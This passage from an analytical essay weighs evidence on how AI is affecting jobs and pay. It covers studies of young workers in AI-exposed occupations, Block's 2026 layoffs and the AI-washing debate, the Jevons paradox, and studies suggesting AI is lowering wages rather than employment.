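A general hiring slowdown is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, whereas many workers in less exposed jobs started at 18. If every employer stopped hiring, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds would fall faster in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones, even without any effect from AI. The Stanford economists respond that they find a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the younger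 sample is small.

Remote work is another possible explanation, since beginners may be harder to train at a distance. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When the Stanford group applied nearly the same method to ADP's payroll records, the link to AI became stronger and the link to remote work mostly vanished. Lambert and Schindler had used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and had identified junior staff by role instead of age. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence connecting graduates' unemployment in 2026 with occupations that allow remote work, so the question remains open despite the ADP results.

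Adjusting for education, measured as the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, changes the estimates most. It halves the relative decline, from 18 percentage points to 9. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, the decline shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. The smaller figures are better estimates of AI's effect if graduates suffered some separate shock, such as learning less during the pandemic. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that degrees provide, the adjustment removes part of that effect.

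Changing the measure of AI exposure doesn't resolve this. The Stanford group tried five alternatives, and young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 10% to 13% with each one. But exposure and education are closely linked. In the original ranking, graduates make up at most 35% of the workforce in each of the least exposed occupations, so comparing the most and least exposed jobs also means comparing jobs that often require a degree with jobs that rarely do.

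## Late 2025 and 2026: executives attribute job cuts to AI

On February 26, 2026, the payments company Block said it was cutting more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff, because of AI. Just over two weeks later, Salmon, Peck and Spiers invited the technologist and writer Paul Ford onto their podcast, Slate Money, to answer their questions about the technology. According to the summary of the episode, *A.I. Is a Hyperobject*, Ford discussed what "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and having an AI system write it) could do for small businesses and large corporations. The summary does not include Salmon's views.

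In a New York Times essay quoted by FlowingData, Ford argued that if vibe coding became a little easier and more reliable, people wouldn't have to wait for the software industry to serve them. His company sells a vibe coding tool, but in Every's *Anthropic's Newest Model Blew This Founder's Mind*, he complained that vibe coding "doesn't finish things."

The effect of AI coding tools on jobs probably depends on who uses them. A small shop might get a booking system it could never have afforded, and it has no programmers to dismiss. A corporation with thousands of engineers could use the same tools to employ fewer, although it would still need people to finish what the tools leave undone. Software companies could also lose customers who now write their own programs, and might then cut staff even though AI had not taken over their work.

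In April the three hosts discussed the shoe company Allbirds, which had announced a move into AI infrastructure to appeal to investors. According to TuneIn's description, they explained why this absurd-sounding plan was clever financial engineering. The Allbirds story wasn't about layoffs, but critics were similarly asking whether Block's talk of AI was mainly for shareholders.

### Block's explanation

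Companies had been naming AI as a reason for job cuts since the previous autumn. Bloomberg's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI Is the Reason for Job Cuts* (2025) cites Lufthansa, which planned to eliminate 4,000 administrative positions by the end of the decade, and the Dutch bank ING, which put nearly 1,000 positions at risk. Both listed AI among several causes. Slashdot's *Job Cuts Driven By AI Are Rising On Wall Street* quotes a New York Times report that Bank of America, Citi and Wells Fargo reduced headcount while reporting strong profits, and that all three gave AI some of the credit.

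Block cut far more deeply and attributed the cut mostly to AI. The company owns Square, which processes card payments for shops, and Cash App, which people use to send each other money. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, argued that smaller, flatter teams could work better with AI. Tech Brew (2026) reported that fewer than 6,000 employees would remain, and that some analysts called the cut the largest, as a share of staff, by any S&P 500 company. Dorsey preferred a single large cut to a series of small ones, which he thought would damage morale. Block made the cut even though its gross profit had risen 17% in 2025 to $10.36 billion, according to the notes to Bloomberg's podcast *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet*.

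Dorsey later explained how he reached the decision. He and his colleagues experimented with AI tools over the holidays at the end of 2025 and found them much more powerful than before. In January they asked what "minimal number of people" could keep the service running, Fortune (2026) reported. Fortune names the models as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3, but both came out in February, so the account may combine tests from different months.

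### The charge of AI-washing

AI-washing means attributing layoffs to AI when they mainly have other causes, such as earlier overhiring. Block was an obvious suspect because it had tripled its headcount between 2019 and 2022. It had also been cutting jobs for some time before February, often after performance reviews. Even with fewer than 6,000 people, it was still well above its 2019 size. Aaron Zamost, a former employee, doubted the AI explanation in a New York Times essay, which beSpacific's *I Worked for Block. Its AI Job Cuts Aren't What They Seem* summarizes.

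Dorsey's explanation requires a very large gain in productivity. If all of Block's roughly 10,000 employees had been doing necessary work, the remaining 6,000 would each have to produce 67% more to maintain output, and nearly twice as much to increase it by 17%. But if 2,000 employees had been surplus, the gain needed to maintain output would fall to 33%, and if 4,000 had been surplus, Block could have made the whole cut without AI.

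The "minimal number" exercise can't separate these cases, because an overstaffed company would also find that it could run with fewer people. Elon Musk dismissed most of Twitter's staff after buying it in 2022, before AI could do much of their work, and the service kept running. But Fortune also reported on a woman who lost her job at Block weeks after joining to build AI. A company that had long known it was overstaffed would have had little reason to recruit her, so the timing fits Dorsey's story of a sudden change of mind, though it also fits careless hiring.

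Overhiring and AI probably both contributed to the cut. Overhiring made a deep cut possible, and better AI may have persuaded Dorsey to make it then and to go further than he otherwise would have. If Block quietly rehires or moves the work to contractors, AI probably wasn't doing that work. If it keeps growing for several years with 6,000 people, Dorsey's account becomes more believable, though surplus staff could still be part of the explanation.

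### Why investors' approval proves little

Block's share price rose sharply after the announcement. Executives own shares and often receive more as pay, so they have a reason to describe job cuts in the way investors will like best. Saying that AI lets the company do more with fewer people suggests that profits will keep growing as the technology improves, while saying that it hired too many people admits bad management. In Fortune's newsletter CEO Daily, Colvin (2025) had already described chief executives becoming bolder about replacing workers.

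The explanation may still be true despite this incentive. An executive would want to attribute job cuts to AI whether the company had replaced workers with it or had merely overhired, so the announcement is poor evidence for either. The rise in the share price doesn't show which is true, because investors may welcome lower costs whatever the reason for the cuts.

The design company ZURB cites a Financial Times finding that companies naming AI as a factor in layoffs trailed the Nasdaq by nearly 10% over the next 30 trading days. Some of these companies may already have been in trouble, and the Nasdaq includes many of the companies that gained most from the AI boom. Still, the finding makes it harder to argue that mentioning AI reliably raises a company's value.

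AI can also cause layoffs without doing anyone's work. An expert interviewed by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, thought Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were cutting staff to pay for chips and data centers. An executive at such a company could truthfully attribute layoffs to AI even if software couldn't do the jobs that were cut.

### Would other companies follow?

Dorsey predicted that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion" and restructure in similar ways. The best support for this prediction is what executives say in private, as in the conversations VandeHei and Allen drew on in May 2025. Executives know their own hiring plans long before economists can see the results, and they have less reason to impress shareholders when speaking privately.

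In *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible*, former Federal Reserve economist Claudia Sahm (2026) rejected the prediction, arguing that Block isn't representative of the tens of millions of US businesses and that Dorsey could have made a different choice. Most of those businesses have no employees besides the owner, so his prediction makes sense only for larger companies. Her argument about choice is more important. A company whose staff become more productive can keep them and produce more, as long as it can sell the extra output.

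Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, argues that such warnings serve as marketing. Her argument is most persuasive when the speaker sells AI, as Amodei does, and less so for Dorsey, who had investors to impress more than buyers of AI. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) calls the AI companies' talk of making people economically obsolete an odd marketing pitch that nevertheless seemed to reflect their honest expectations. A sincere forecast can still help sales, so Smith and Olson may both be right.

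The evidence from other employers mostly supports Sahm. The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) cites surveys in which most executives expect AI to create jobs or have little effect on hiring. Slok's *AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them* (2026) reports that in a New York Fed survey from August 2026, 34% of service firms using AI were retraining staff because of it and only 4% reported layoffs. Among manufacturers, 22% were retraining staff and none reported layoffs. By late September, new claims for unemployment benefits had been below 200,000 for two weeks in a row, and Berger's *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026) described layoffs as even lower than in the first half of the year.

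Seven months after the announcement, most companies were not copying Block. But a company can retrain its existing staff while hiring fewer graduates. A survey that counts each firm equally may also miss a few very large employers that plan to shrink.

### Amodei and the Jevons paradox

By early May 2026 Amodei had softened his warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he had begun to talk about the Jevons paradox, and described this as walking back his predictions. The paradox is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Efficiency made steam power cheaper, and people found many more uses for it.

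The same could happen with office work. Suppose AI halves the labor needed for a software project. Programmers would have 50% more work if lower prices led customers to order three times as many projects, but 25% less if customers ordered only one and a half times as many. Employment grows only if demand more than doubles, which the paradox doesn't guarantee.

Even if the total amount of work grows, beginners may not get it if AI does the simple parts of every project. So Amodei's use of the idea weakens his forecast of mass unemployment more than his concern about entry-level jobs. The change also complicates the charge of marketing. His commercial interest isn't enough to show which forecast to believe, because a frightening one may help sell AI to employers and a reassuring one may help with a public that has turned against it.

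### Slok's hypothesis about wages

Torsten Slok of Apollo had argued for much of 2026 that AI's effect on the labor market was invisible, and in late May he published a note headed "Zero Evidence of AI-Related Job Losses". Two months later he proposed that economists had been looking for the effect in the wrong place. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), he and Sania Edlich suggested that companies were retaining their workers but paying them less than they otherwise would have, and so keeping the gains from AI.

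They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's records of which tasks people do with Claude. An occupation counted as highly exposed if those tasks made up at least half of its work, weighted by importance. They then measured how pay in exposed occupations changed relative to the others once ChatGPT was available, controlling for permanent differences between occupations and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. For example, if real pay rose 1% in exposed occupations and 8% in the rest, the estimate would be a relative decline of about 7%.

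The result was a relative decline of 6.7%, with no statistically significant effect on employment. Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing a combined $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

The finding about wages is stronger than the claim that job counts are intact. The paper's central estimate for employment is also a fall of about 6%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 21% to a rise of 11%, which is too wide to show that companies are leaving employment unchanged. In service occupations, where pay fell most, the estimated fall in employment was also statistically significant, although few occupations contributed to that result.

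The wage finding has problems too. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reports that only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, including computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts. It adds that data-center construction has raised the pay of electricians and builders, which widens the gap without reducing anyone's wages. The wage data come from a government survey that combines about three years of responses in each annual estimate, so most of the responses behind the 2023 figures predate ChatGPT. Measuring exposure with one company's chat records is also risky. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) found that switching to another platform's records could nearly double an estimated effect on employment, and that consumer and business records from the same company could show opposite effects.

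Other economists were cautious, according to a summary of their comments to CNBC in 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026). Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute thought the sample was too small to be convincing. Acemoglu saw no persuasive evidence yet that AI had significantly changed pay in any industry or group, but he did see growing evidence that it was affecting entry-level jobs. He also thought lower pay could eventually be the main effect in the United States, where people change jobs often and the safety net is fairly weak.

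Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) published better evidence for the hypothesis in August, in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*. They studied industries that rely on office work, such as finance and professional services, and measured each occupation's exposure by what AI could do in it, not by chat records. They controlled for wider slumps by comparing occupations within the same industry or firm. Median pay fell by 4.9% in highly exposed occupations relative to barely exposed ones, with no detectable change in employment. Starting pay in new positions fell by 10.8%, although the data provider estimates many of those salaries from job titles and other information.

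The decline was about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, with no clear effect on senior staff. It also affected junior employees over 40, not just young people. Workers in exposed occupations also moved directly to another employer less often, and their decisions to leave depended less on pay than before. Employers have less need to offer raises when their staff have fewer other jobs to move to.

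These results conflict with the Stanford payroll study, which found fewer young people in exposed jobs but hardly any difference in base salaries. The employment findings are easy to reconcile, because workers aged 22 to 25 are too few to change total employment much. The pay findings are harder to reconcile. Offers to new staff can fall before existing salaries change, which may explain the weaker starting pay, but Azar and colleagues also found that pay fell across all staff.

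Executives' announcements may hold down pay. Axios suggests that constant talk of replacing people could frighten workers out of asking for raises or changing jobs, and Phil Camporeale of JPMorgan sees people in industries exposed to AI asking for less because they are more desperate to keep their jobs. If so, AI could lower pay even at employers that haven't started using it.
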